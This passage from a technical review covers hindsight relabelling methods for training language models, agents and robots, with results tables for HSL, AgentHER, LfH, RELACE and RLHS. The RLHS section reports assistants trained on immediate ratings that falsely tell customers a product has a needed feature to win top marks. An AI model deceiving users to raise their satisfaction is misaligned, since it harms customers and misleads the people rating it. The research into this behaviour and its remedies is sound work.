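Training on forward pairs alone improved the model on the first turn of a conversation but made it worse on later turns. Adding the reverse pairs improved it on all three turns, and its lead over forward-only training grew from 0.7 points on the first turn to 4.3 on the third. Most of the third-turn lead came from avoiding the decline caused by forward-only training, since the model gained only 1 point over the starting model on that turn.

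Shuffled prompts recovered about half of the lead on the second and third turns, even though they did not describe what the responses had achieved. Much of the benefit may therefore come from limiting how hard training pushes down the failed responses, whatever the prompt, though matching prompts still added something. Mechanical reversal raised the accuracy under achieved prompts to 32.9%, about half of what the full method reached, while duplicating 282 forward pairs left it at 6.8%. The accuracy test somewhat favours the full method, because its examples come from the same procedure as that method's training data.

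The forward-only model is also a weak baseline because its training went badly. Its average response on IFBench grew from 1,584 tokens to 5,920, compared with 2,565 for the full method. By step 100, even its chosen responses had negative implicit scores, a sign of the likelihood displacement described earlier. Its checkpoint at step 60 scored 36.2 on IFBench, higher than the full method's 35.5, but was still 2.6 points behind on Multi-IF. A remedy aimed at displacement, such as Gate-DPO, might achieve some of the same gains without new prompts, but the experiments didn't include one.

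The IFEval result is probably too favourable as well. In the separate check with three random seeds, the full method averaged 88.8 and forward-only training 87.8, a lead of 1 point instead of 3.

On wider tests, training on forward pairs alone lowered some scores, and the full method restored them. On tau2-bench's retail tasks, where the model uses tools to serve a customer, the starting model scored 43.8%, compared with 36.6% after forward-only training and 43.8% with the full method. The full method matched the starting model to two decimal places on this test and three others. Matches this close are odd when responses are sampled at random, and the results come from a single run.

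#### Function calls

The method looks more natural when a model calls software functions. If a user asks for the weather in Leeds and the model requests it for Leicester, changing the prompt to ask about Leicester makes the call correct. A user is just as likely to ask about Leicester, and a program can check exactly whether the call matches the new prompt.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt the data for this setting, using only calls that had the right function but at least one wrong value. They trained on 342 forward and 51 reverse pairs. Accuracy on complete calls was 86.9%, up from 86.0% with forward pairs alone. The model produced the right call for both the original and the achieved request in 48.9% of cases, up from 44.3%.

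Forward-only training did much less damage here, probably because the request names the correct value, which gives the model an obvious cue for when each call is right. With forward pairs alone, the model favoured the right call under 75.9% of the achieved requests, and adding reverse pairs raised this to 82.4%. The benefit of reverse pairs was uneven in longer tasks. On tau-bench, overall accuracy fell from the starting model's 49.7% to 40.0% with forward pairs and recovered to 47.9% with reverse pairs.

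All these experiments used small models. Two further checks, on Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, showed IFBench gains of 1.3 to 4.1 points over forward-only training. Each training run took only about 1.6 GPU-hours, but building the data took about 2,500 calls to a much stronger teacher model. The student generated all the responses, while the teacher identified what each failed response had achieved and assessed whether the new prompt was fair. A developer training a model as capable as the best available teacher would have to rely on the model's own judgement or on human checks. Programs can check step counts and function arguments, but not whether an explanation is complete.

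### When a wrong answer can become right

Arithmetic errors are hard to relabel. Bidirectional Preference Synthesis excludes mathematical errors because no truthful request would make "7 × 8 = 54" a good answer. Hindsight Instruction Relabeling accepts such an answer by changing the instruction to request a wrong one. In some puzzles, however, a developer can change the target so that a failed attempt becomes a correct solution.

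Countdown is a puzzle of this kind. The player combines given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 2, 5, 6 and 9 and the target is 27. One solution is (5 − 2) × 6 + 9. If the model instead writes (9 − 5) × 6 + 2 = 26, it misses the target, but its arithmetic is correct. Changing the target to 26 makes the response a valid solution.

All four premises look reasonable for Countdown. A target of 26 is as legitimate as 27 and as likely to appear in a puzzle, and a program can confirm that the expression reaches it. Both puzzles also require the same skill, searching through combinations. Countdown is about as close as a language task gets to a robot pushing a box, because any outcome within the rules could have been the goal.

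The relabelling is sound only if the mistake lies in the choice of steps and not in the calculations. Suppose the model writes (9 − 5) × 6 + 2 = 27. Changing the target to 27 would count a false equation as a success. Changing it to the true value, 26, isn't enough either, because the response would still end in "= 27" and training on it would teach the model the false equation. A program therefore has to check each intermediate result as well as the final expression, and discard or correct any response that contains an error.

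A response whose equations are all true may still not fit its new target. Models often write out their reasoning, and this one might have written "I need 27, so I should start from 9" before arriving at 26. The new prompt asks for 26, so the reasoning is for the wrong number. Training on the whole text could teach the model to ignore the target when it reasons. Training on only the final expression would avoid this but teach the model less about how to search.

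Word problems are harder to relabel because the answer depends on the situation described. Suppose a problem asks how many eggs are in 12 boxes of 6, and the model adds the numbers to get 18. Changing the expected answer to 18 would make the training data wrong. Someone would have to rewrite the story, for example as 12 eggs in one basket and 6 in another, and then check that the model's explanation fits the new story and doesn't mention boxes of six. Relabelling also can't teach the model that the original story called for multiplication. A forward pair under the original problem, with the correct solution preferred, would address that directly.

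A more cautious approach in Countdown is to keep the new target but discard the old response. The policy then generates new attempts at the relabelled puzzle, and a program scores them. The old expression is used only to show that the puzzle has a solution the policy can produce, so the faulty reasoning behind it never enters the training data. The drawback is that the policy has to sample more responses and find the solution again.

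## Relabelling the recorded runs of agents

An agent is a language model that acts step by step, for example by clicking on a website and reading the page that appears. Long tasks give it many chances to fail. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of success, the agent completes the task in only 36% of its attempts. Every attempt also takes many calls to the model, and sometimes time on a real robot. Ding (2026) estimates in *AgentHER* that developers who train only on successes discard 60% to 75% of the runs they collect.

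Many failed runs complete a different task along the way. As in hindsight experience replay, relabelling them with that task is valid because a website responds to clicks in the same way whatever the agent was asked to do.

### A purchase that went wrong

Suppose a tenant asks an agent to buy a brass radiator key in a pack of two, for under $8. The agent takes six steps:

1. Search for "brass radiator key 2 pack".
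2. Open a listing for a thermostat valve.
3. Go back to the results.
4. Open a listing for a brass radiator key.
5. Select the pack of four, which costs $11.
6. Buy it.

The purchase has the wrong pack size and costs too much, so the run fails. A second model, the relabeller, reads the record and notes the product, the option selected and the price on the last page. It then writes a new request to buy a brass radiator key in a pack of four for under $12. The new training example is this request followed by the run's six steps.

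Steps 2 and 3 contributed nothing to the purchase, so the agent shouldn't learn to imitate them. In step 1, the agent had to search for something, but its search terms specified a pack of two, and imitating them would teach it to type the wrong pack size. Any reasoning the agent wrote between steps could have the same fault, as in the Countdown example. The last of the four premises is the weakest here, because the new example can teach the agent how to find and buy a radiator key, but not how to stay under $8.

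### Hindsight Supervised Learning

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Spinning Straw into Gold*, relabel runs continually while the agent trains. Their method, Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL), repeats four steps:

1. The current policy attempts 18 tasks from the training set.
2. The relabeller reads each record and lists every goal the agent achieved, using a description of the possible goals. It does this for successful runs too, since they may have completed other tasks on the way.
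3. For each goal, HSL keeps the run up to the step that achieved it. The relabeller marks every action as relevant or irrelevant to that goal.
4. The policy learns to imitate the relevant actions in the 100 most recent relabelled examples. It also keeps imitating correct demonstrations from the original dataset, which get 70% of the weight in the loss.

Li and colleagues mask irrelevant actions, leaving them in the text that the policy reads but not counting them towards the loss. In the radiator-key run, this would exclude steps 2 and 3 from the loss. Step 1 is relevant but wrong in its details, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no label can't express this. For shopping tasks, they also instruct the relabeller to compare the purchase with the agent's own search terms, which should at least flag the mismatch.

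Easy goals turn up more often than hard ones, so HSL samples each example with a weight of

w = (n/T)^0.8 · n,

where T is the number of actions and n the number of relevant ones. The radiator-key run has four relevant actions out of six and a weight of 2.9. If the agent had needed 20 actions to do the same thing, the weight would be 1.1. A harder task with 12 relevant actions out of 18 would get 8.7.

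Li and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much the policy's choices differ from an expert's. The bound falls as the policy fits the demonstrations and relabelled runs better, and rises with δ, the difference between the relabelled behaviour and the expert's. This gives a reason to mask wasteful actions, but the bound is very loose because it multiplies δ by 2(T − 1), where T is now the maximum number of steps. ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks described in text, allows 40 steps, so the multiplier is 78. The difference between the policy and the expert can't exceed 1 by definition, so the bound is uninformative once δ is above 0.013.

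#### Results and data savings

The agent was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the relabeller was a Llama model with 70 billion. PlanCraft tests crafting in a simplified Minecraft, and WebShop simulates an online shop. The table shows success rates in percent, except for WebShop, where the score gives partial credit. The PlanCraft figures come from one run, and the others are averages of three runs. BAGEL also uses the 70B model to label the agent's runs, but only once, before training.

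| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | PlanCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 79.5 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 62.6 |
| BAGEL | 88.1 | 87.1 | 69.2 | 63.5 |
| Imitation with HSL | 93.6 | 96.3 | 75.1 | 66.5 |
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 69.3 |
| DPO with HSL | 92.9 | 95.3 | 75.4 | 70.3 |

HSL helped most on ALFWorld, where one run can achieve several goals. A WebShop run ends with a single purchase, so it can yield only one new example. HSL raised DPO's score there by just 1 point.

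HSL also reduced the need for demonstrations more on ALFWorld than on WebShop. With 800 demonstrations, DPO with HSL completed 92.5% of ALFWorld tasks in new rooms, compared with 82.8% for DPO trained on more than 3,200. On WebShop, DPO with HSL scored 65.5 with 1,000 demonstrations, well short of the 69.5 that DPO reached with the full set of more than 1,800. HSL needs more computation, with relabelling taking 62 of the about 98 seconds in each training step.

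Li and colleagues checked 200 relabelled examples by hand and found 180 (90%) correct. In one of the mistakes, the agent cooled a tomato using the fridge, and the relabeller described the run as putting a cool tomato in the fridge, although the agent never left it there. Recognising what a run achieved seems to be much easier than achieving it. When prompted to do the ALFWorld tasks itself, the relabeller completed only 34% in familiar rooms and 21% in new ones.

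#### Why masking and intermediate goals matter

The ablations on ALFWorld show which parts of HSL produced the gains. All versions in the table started from imitation, and the figures are success rates in percent.

| Version | 800 demonstrations, familiar rooms | 800 demonstrations, new rooms | All demonstrations, familiar rooms | All demonstrations, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relabelling | 62.9 | 55.2 | 82.1 | 78.4 |
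| HSL | 85.0 | 83.6 | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| HSL without masking | 62.9 | 58.2 | 87.1 | 90.3 |
| HSL without reweighting | 82.1 | 80.0 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| Only the final goals of failed runs | 79.3 | 67.9 | 75.7 | 70.2 |

With 800 demonstrations, removing the masking eliminated nearly all of the benefit. A weak agent often wanders back and forth, and imitating whole runs teaches it to keep wandering.

The method in the last row is the closest to earlier relabelling methods, and with all the demonstrations it did worse than no relabelling. Li and colleagues point out that a well-trained agent produces few failed runs. The remaining failures may also be unusually poor examples. Most of HSL's benefit for a strong agent therefore came from goals that the agent achieved while pursuing a different goal, including during successful runs.

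### AgentHER

HSL relies on a list of possible goals, which real websites don't provide. Ding's method, AgentHER, lets the relabeller write any request that fits the run. It processes a stored collection of failures in four stages:

1. A detector classifies each failure. It rejects runs with nothing usable in them and runs with major errors, such as invented observations.
2. An extractor lists the facts that the run established.
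3. The relabeller, GPT-4o mini, reads this list and writes a natural request that the run would satisfy, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the whole run and gives its own confidence. If both are at least 0.5, AgentHER accepts the request. Otherwise the relabeller can try again, up to three times in all.
4. A program converts the accepted runs into training data.

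If no attempt passes both models, the published algorithm can fall back on a request in which the relabeller's confidence was between 0.4 and 0.5. The verifier never checks these requests, even though their labels are the least certain.

Ding used GPT-3.5 Turbo to collect 3,000 failed runs on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and AgentHER accepted 2,144 of them. ToolBench, which tests whether agents can call software tools, provided another 5,000 failures. The table shows success rates in percent on tasks not used to collect the runs. Agent Workflow Memory, the strongest baseline, extracts reusable routines from successful runs.

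| Training data | WebArena, Qwen2.5-7B | WebArena, GPT-4o | ToolBench, Qwen2.5-7B | ToolBench, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 13.7 | 44.6 | 53.2 |
| Failures with their original requests | 13.9 | 18.0 | 54.8 | 61.4 |
| Successes only | 17.8 | 22.3 | 61.2 | 67.8 |
| Successes with Agent Workflow Memory | 22.4 | 25.6 | 66.4 | 72.4 |
| AgentHER | 26.5 | 29.9 | 72.6 | 75.4 |

Relabelling made failed runs considerably more useful than they were with their original requests. With a single judge and half of the 500 successful WebArena runs, AgentHER matched training on all 500. Relabelling the 3,000 failures cost about $3 and took 26 minutes.

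Some of the published numbers are odd, however. The WebArena test has 200 tasks, so a single deterministic run can only score a multiple of 0.5%. Ding reports a deterministic score of 8.2% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, which would be 16.4 tasks. The large differences in the table may well be real, but small ones deserve little weight, especially as each score is uncertain by about 3 points with only 200 tasks.

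#### What the verifier adds

Three annotators judged samples of the accepted WebArena examples and found 97.1% valid with the verifier and 94.1% without it. When the same model filled both roles, 95.6% were valid, which suggests that two different models are less likely to make the same mistake. The verifier raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate by only 0.8 points, which amounts to one or two tasks.

The confidence threshold made a larger difference. Without it, 15% of the labels were wrong and success fell from 26.5% to 22.3%. Attaching random requests to the runs gave 20.4%, still above the 17.8% from training on successful runs alone. Some of AgentHER's gain may therefore come from seeing more examples of how to use a website, regardless of the request attached to them.

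Ding also trains on preference pairs that contain the same run twice, matched with the new request in the chosen version and the original request in the rejected one. Removing these pairs lowered success by 2.5 points. Ding applies DPO's formula to them, but DPO's derivation doesn't cover them because it requires both responses to have the same prompt. The loss makes the run more likely under the request it satisfied and less likely under the one it didn't satisfy, much like the contrastive loss in Hindsight Instruction Relabeling.

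One of Ding's examples shows how a bad label can pass both models. The original request was for a user's open issues on the coding site GitLab that had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered for the recently updated ones, and reported eight open issues with none out of date. The correct answer was the other three. The relabelled request is for all open issues with their labels and dates. Both models accepted it with confidence above 0.85 because the 11 issues appear in the record, but the agent's final answer still reports only eight.

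### Better ways to check a run

A judge that only reads the record can easily make this kind of mistake. In *ANCHOR* (2026), which generates training runs for agents that use a computer's graphical interface, a model and people agreed in 87 of 100 cases on whether a run matched its task description. People also make mistakes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rejected eight of 30 runs that an earlier benchmark's annotators had marked as successes.

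Letting the judge run its own checks seems to help. *Interlock* (2026) compares two ways of selecting runs for training with the same judge model. In the first, the judge read a text description of the files before and after the run. In the second, it could open the files and write scripts to test them. Training on the second selection gave better results on all four measures, and the judge generated only 11% more tokens. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that uses more compute, making tens of model and tool calls per run, and abstains when the recording contains no evidence about a requirement. Abstaining would suit relabelling well, since a developer with thousands of failed runs can skip the doubtful ones.

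A correct run can still be a poor example if it is inefficient. *Fara-1.5* (2026) uses a separate judge to rate each run's efficiency from 1 to 5 and keeps only those rated 4 or above. HSL's masking discards less data because it can keep the useful steps of an inefficient run, but it depends on the relabeller judging every step correctly.

Another approach is to have the agent attempt the new task from scratch. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) does this with rewritten versions of failed tasks, and about half of the failures become successes. Because the agent produces the new run for the new request, the search terms and reasoning should fit. However, this requires another run, and an agent that reached its first outcome by accident may not reach it again. Kirtania and colleagues use the results to write a knowledge base that the agent consults,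 so their experiments don't show how well the new runs would work as training data.

### Relabelling groups of robot attempts

HSL and AgentHER mostly train agents by imitation. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* combines relabelling with GRPO to train vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. Its method, Learning from Hindsight (LfH), is meant to improve the robot on a particular task it still fails, so it tests the fourth premise directly.

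LfH relabels any group of eight attempts with an average reward below 0.8, including groups of complete failures, which would otherwise give GRPO no training signal. It picks one failed attempt at random and prompts a model that accepts video to describe what the robot did. The model can answer "nothing" if the robot never touched an object. Otherwise, its description becomes the new instruction for the whole group, and the model scores all eight attempts against it, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for uncertain cases.

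The group has to share one instruction because GRPO's rewards are relative. Suppose the robot should put a green container in a bowl, and all eight attempts fail. If each attempt got its own accurate description, every reward would be 1 and GRPO would still learn nothing. If the whole group instead got the instruction "put the tape in the bowl", which two attempts satisfy, those two would have adjusted rewards of 1.73 and the other six −0.58. The policy would then learn what distinguishes putting the tape in the bowl from failing to.

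The robot chose its movements under the old instruction, and the update should correct for this. The exact correction takes the probability of each movement under the new instruction, divides it by the probability under the old one, and multiplies these ratios across all the steps so far. In long attempts the product is close to zero, with a median of about 2 in a trillion. LfH uses only the current step's ratio, whose median is 0.94. This introduces some bias but keeps training stable, whereas the exact correction did worse than ordinary GRPO.

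#### Progress on the original task

In the clearest test, a simulated robot had to close a microwave, and none of its early attempts succeeded. With GRPO, success stayed at 0%. With LfH, which trained on attempts relabelled as other tasks, such as putting a mug in the microwave or pulling its door open, success at closing it rose to 60% by step 60 and eventually to 94%. Shuffling the new instructions among the groups, with the movements and rewards unchanged, brought success back down to 0%. The improvement therefore depended on instructions that matched what the robot had done.

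On a wider set of simulated tasks, averaged over four random seeds, LfH needed about 6 training steps to match the level GRPO reached after 30, so it used about a fifth as many attempts. Paraphrasing the original instruction, rescoring attempts without changing the instruction, and assigning random rewards all helped much less. On a real robot arm, 160 attempts at putting the green container in the bowl raised the success rate from 0% to 56% with LfH and to 22% with GRPO. Each method had only one real-world training run, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The comparison of attempts also leaves out the video model's computation, which took about 155 seconds per training step on eight high-end GPUs.

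For LfH, relabelling every group worked less well than relabelling only those below 0.8. HSL benefited from relabelling successful runs because it extracts additional goals from them, while LfH gives each group a single new instruction, which adds little when most attempts already succeed. Imitation did badly in this setting. Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, adapted to one set of the robot tasks, reached 1.5% after 20 steps, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for LfH.

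### Assigning credit to steps instead of changing the goal

Hindsight can also help without replacing the original request. When a run succeeds, GRPO rewards all its actions equally, including unnecessary ones. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) keeps the original request and reward but uses the final outcome to estimate which steps mattered.

After a run ends, RELACE shows the policy the same situation at each step twice, once with the original request and once with an instruction to reach the final page that the agent actually reached. It does not generate new actions. It measures how probable the recorded action is in each case, using the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Call these values p_t and h_t for step t. Then

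u_t = h_t / p_t

weight_t = u_t / (average u over the run), limited to between 0.8 and 1.2

target_t = weight_t · γ^(T−t) · R,

where R is the run's reward, T the number of steps and γ a discount that favours actions closer to the end.

Suppose a successful shopping run has three actions. Knowing the final page raises the probability of the search from 0.50 to 0.55, lowers that of opening an irrelevant listing from 0.20 to 0.12, and raises that of the purchase from 0.60 to 0.78. The ratios of the new probabilities to the old are 1.1, 0.6 and 1.3, which average 1. Limiting them to between 0.8 and 1.2 gives weights of 1.1, 0.8 and 1.2, so opening the irrelevant listing gets the least weight.

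RELACE averages each target with the next step's, then compares this average with the targets of other actions taken from nearly the same page in other runs. It uses the result to adjust GRPO's usual reward for that action. In successful runs, the adjustment can raise an action's reward but never lower it, in case the comparison is wrong.

Bayes' rule shows what the ratio would mean if the probabilities were exact:

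P(action | state, success) / P(action | state) = P(success | state, action) / P(success | state).

If an agent succeeds 40% of the time from a given page and 60% of the time after a particular click, the click's ratio is 1.5. *GraphHCA* (2026) estimates these success rates directly, which avoids running the policy a second time. RELACE relies on the policy's own estimates of which actions lead to the final page. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe the weights as a measure of relevance, not of causal contribution. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) introduced HCAPO, the method RELACE builds on, and warns that such estimates may be imprecise for small models.

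#### Results

The table shows success rates in percent for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. HCAPO uses an action's probability given the outcome, without dividing by its original probability. GiGPO compares actions from the same state without using hindsight, and GraphGPO estimates each action's progress from a graph of all the runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
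|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 71.4 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 68.5 | 91.4 | 73.8 |
| GiGPO | 90.9 | 73.8 | 94.3 | 78.4 |
| GraphGPO | 92.7 | 78.7 | 95.3 | 80.3 |
| RELACE | 96.4 | 79.4 | 97.7 | 82.3 |

RELACE scored highest in every column, though its lead over GraphGPO on WebShop with the small model is well within the variation between runs. Hindsight scoring took only about 8% of training time. Without any training, GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model, completed 86.0% of the ALFWorld tasks but only 25.3% of the WebShop tasks, so high scores on WebShop may largely reflect familiarity with that particular shop.

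It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the ratio. RELACE used a discount γ of 0.6, while GiGPO used 0.95. At 0.6, moving an action one step closer to the end multiplies its target by 1.67 before the averaging, while the hindsight weights of two actions can differ by a factor of at most 1.5. RELACE therefore favours short runs much more strongly than GiGPO, and this alone could help. In the WebShop ablation, using h_t as the weight gave 75.8%, compared with 79.4% for the full method, which supports dividing by the original probability. Setting every weight to 1 and leaving the rest of RELACE unchanged would be a more useful test, but Chakrabarti and Indurthi don't report it.

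RELACE also can't replace relabelling for tasks that an agent always fails. If R is 0, every target in the run is 0, whatever the weights. If every run in a group were like the radiator-key purchase, and buying the wrong pack earned no reward, the policy would learn nothing from the group. HSL or AgentHER could still turn each run into an example of buying a pack of four.

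## Judging past behaviour again with later information

Sometimes only the judgement has to change, while the request and the response stay the same. Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The shop has two 8K models, for $1,438 and $1,860, and a third model for $1,010 whose listing gives no resolution. The assistant says that the $1,010 model has 8K. The customer gives the conversation top marks, buys the television, and discovers at home that it lacks 8K. The customer would now rate the conversation much lower.

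Training on the first rating rewards the false claim. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for the rating only after the evaluator has seen what happened. Their test cases include these three televisions.

### Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation

An evaluator who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess the outcome, and the guess depends on what the assistant said. Suppose an 8K television is worth 1 to a customer and any other is worth −1, and the one they are considering has a 30% chance of being 8K. Buying it is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. If the assistant's claim makes the customer 95% confident that it is 8K, they expect it to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Liang and colleagues call the 0.9 the foresight value and the −0.4 the hindsight value. An assistant can raise the foresight value by exaggerating, but this doesn't change the hindsight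 value.

Waiting for real customers to suffer from bad advice would be slow and hard to justify, so Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) simulates the consequences:

1. A simulated customer consults the chatbots of two shops about three products, then picks one or leaves.
2. A world model, meaning a model that predicts the consequences of actions, works out what happened next, such as whether the product had the feature the customer needed.
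3. The simulated customer sees the outcome and says which shop gave the better service.
4. The preferred conversation becomes the chosen one in a DPO pair, or the pair helps to train a reward model for PPO.

Llama-3.1-70B plays both the customer and the world model. The immediate-feedback baseline skips the second step. The losses are standard, so outcomes affect training only by changing which conversation is preferred. With partial hindsight the customer learns only part of the outcome, as a real buyer would, while oracle hindsight gives the customer full information.

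Liang and colleagues also prove that judgements approach the ideal as the evaluator sees further ahead. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the probability of preferring one conversation to another lies between σ(b(ΔR − e)) and σ(b(ΔR + e)), where

e = γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

Here ΔR is the true difference in total reward, b measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better outcome, and γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error e falls from 9 with no hindsight to 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. With γ = 0.99 it is still about 60 after 50 steps, so the evaluator must wait a very long time to judge advice with slow consequences. The theorem covers only the consequences that the evaluator hasn't seen yet. It assumes that the consequences shown to the evaluator are real, which a simulator can't guarantee.

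#### Satisfaction and utility in three tasks

The three tasks involve shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each option has a price and eight features, and each feature may be present, absent or unspecified. The assistant sees this list, but the customer has to ask about it. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

A utility score measures what the customer really gets. Leaving without buying scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In the television example, the $1,438 model scores 1, the $1,860 model 0.77 and the $1,010 model −1.

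The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B with partial hindsight. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, nearly every customer was delighted, but most bought something they couldn't use. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers made one and would have been better off buying nothing. PPO did more harm than DPO, probably because fresh conversations gave it more chances to find claims that please customers. Hindsight feedback raised average utility to 0.18, which is only a little better than buying nothing.

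When Llama-3-8B was the assistant for restaurants and courses, training on immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while training on hindsight feedback raised utility substantially. Training on the shopping data also affected performance on other tasks. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up statements, Llama-3-8B scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training on hindsight feedback.

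#### The human experiment

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people consulted a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten consulted one trained with hindsight. Each participant had a requirement to meet and asked about features and prices. The models had generated their replies in advance. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

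| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

The statistical tests overstate the strength of the evidence. Liang and colleagues report p = 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference in utility, but everyone in a scenario drew on the same prepared replies, so the data are closer to ten independent cases than to 200. The hindsight model did consistently better across the ten scenarios, which is better evidence than the p-value.

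#### Simulators that make mistakes

Outcomes in these tasks are easy to simulate, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Even Llama-2-7B, the assistant's own model, was good enough. Using it as the simulator gave a utility of 0.12 instead of 0.18, a difference within the error. It is much harder to predict whether a tenant will manage to bleed a radiator, or how a course will affect someone's career. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages.

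They argue that the simulator's mistakes do limited harm because the assistant's words can't influence them. This is right about lies about a particular product, but the assistant also influences which product the customer buys. If the simulator wrongly predicts that one brand never breaks down, the assistant can win comparisons by steering everyone to that brand without lying. Training could exploit this error just as it exploits errors in a reward model.

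The simulated customers also need to behave like real ones. In a separate check with ten scenarios and 30 people for each, the model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. The ten matches are encouraging but still compatible with a true agreement rate of about 74%.

#### Outcomes that nobody notices

Hindsight helps only if the evaluator can see what went wrong. In one failure that Liang and colleagues published, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two qualified, at $950 and $770, but the assistant, trained with partial hindsight, said that only the $950 one had adjustable racks, and the customer bought it. The harm was small (the utility was 770/950 = 0.81), but a later check of the racks would not have revealed it.

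An assistant can also discourage a customer from making a good purchase. In the human experiment, people who bought nothing received no new information, so they could not discover that a suitable product had been available. Oracle hindsight should catch both mistakes, but it requires facts that real customers rarely learn.

### Learning from what users write next

Real users sometimes report outcomes themselves. Suppose the customer returns to the chat and writes that the television is only 4K. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use such messages without asking anyone for a rating. They show the model the user's next message and compute how probable each token of the original response would have been with that knowledge. The training signal for token i is

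A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)],

where x is the conversation up to the response, y is the response and o is the user's next message. If the complaint lowers the probability of "8K" from 0.60 to 0.06, then A_i = log 0.1 = −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. If the probability of "television" stays the same, its signal is 0. A pairwise label can't separate the false claim from the harmless words around it in this way. The calculation resembles RELACE's credit for an agent's steps, with the user's message in place of the final page.

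The team trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT. One run used conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback, and another used a random sample of the same size.

| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
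| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were small but required no labelling, and selecting conversations with feedback clearly helped. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the AlpacaEval score rose by 8.2 points, while the score on hard prompts fell by 1.2. Training that model only to imitate ChatGPT's responses cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the method wasn't just copying them. The signals were close to zero when a user changed the subject, which explains why random conversations did little harm.

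Users complain often enough for their complaints to be useful in training. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that 26.5% of user messages in WildChat retried a request and included some feedback, while only 1.3% expressed satisfaction. In their method, the model rewrites its response using the feedback, and DPO then trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. Training on such rewrites raised average accuracy on mathematics and other reasoning tasks from 26.5% to 31.8%, though the feedback in that experiment came from simulated users.

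For the ordinary chats, Jin and colleagues kept the real users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's responses with new ones from Llama, so a user's complaint may concern a fault that the new response doesn't have. They discard rewrites that a reward model scores below the original, which should remove some of these mismatches. The problem is general, because a real reply exists only for the response the user saw. A ranked list of four responses could therefore come with at most one real reaction. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes training an assistant to predict users' reactions to its drafts, which requires a simulated user for every draft the assistant didn't show.

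#### Do the replies help?

In an earlier study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that learning from the content of users' feedback improved performance on the short questions of MT-Bench but not on the longer, more complex ones of WildBench. They concluded that such feedback is noisy.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, partly blame the evaluations. They took good answers to 500 hard prompts and damaged each in four ways, for example by reversing cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. Models then tried to repair the answers with and without simulated user feedback. Feedback raised the share of answers repaired from 86% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 43% to 78% for Qwen3-8B. With real users' feedback on real responses, the shares rose from 70% to 89% and from 26%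 to 53%.

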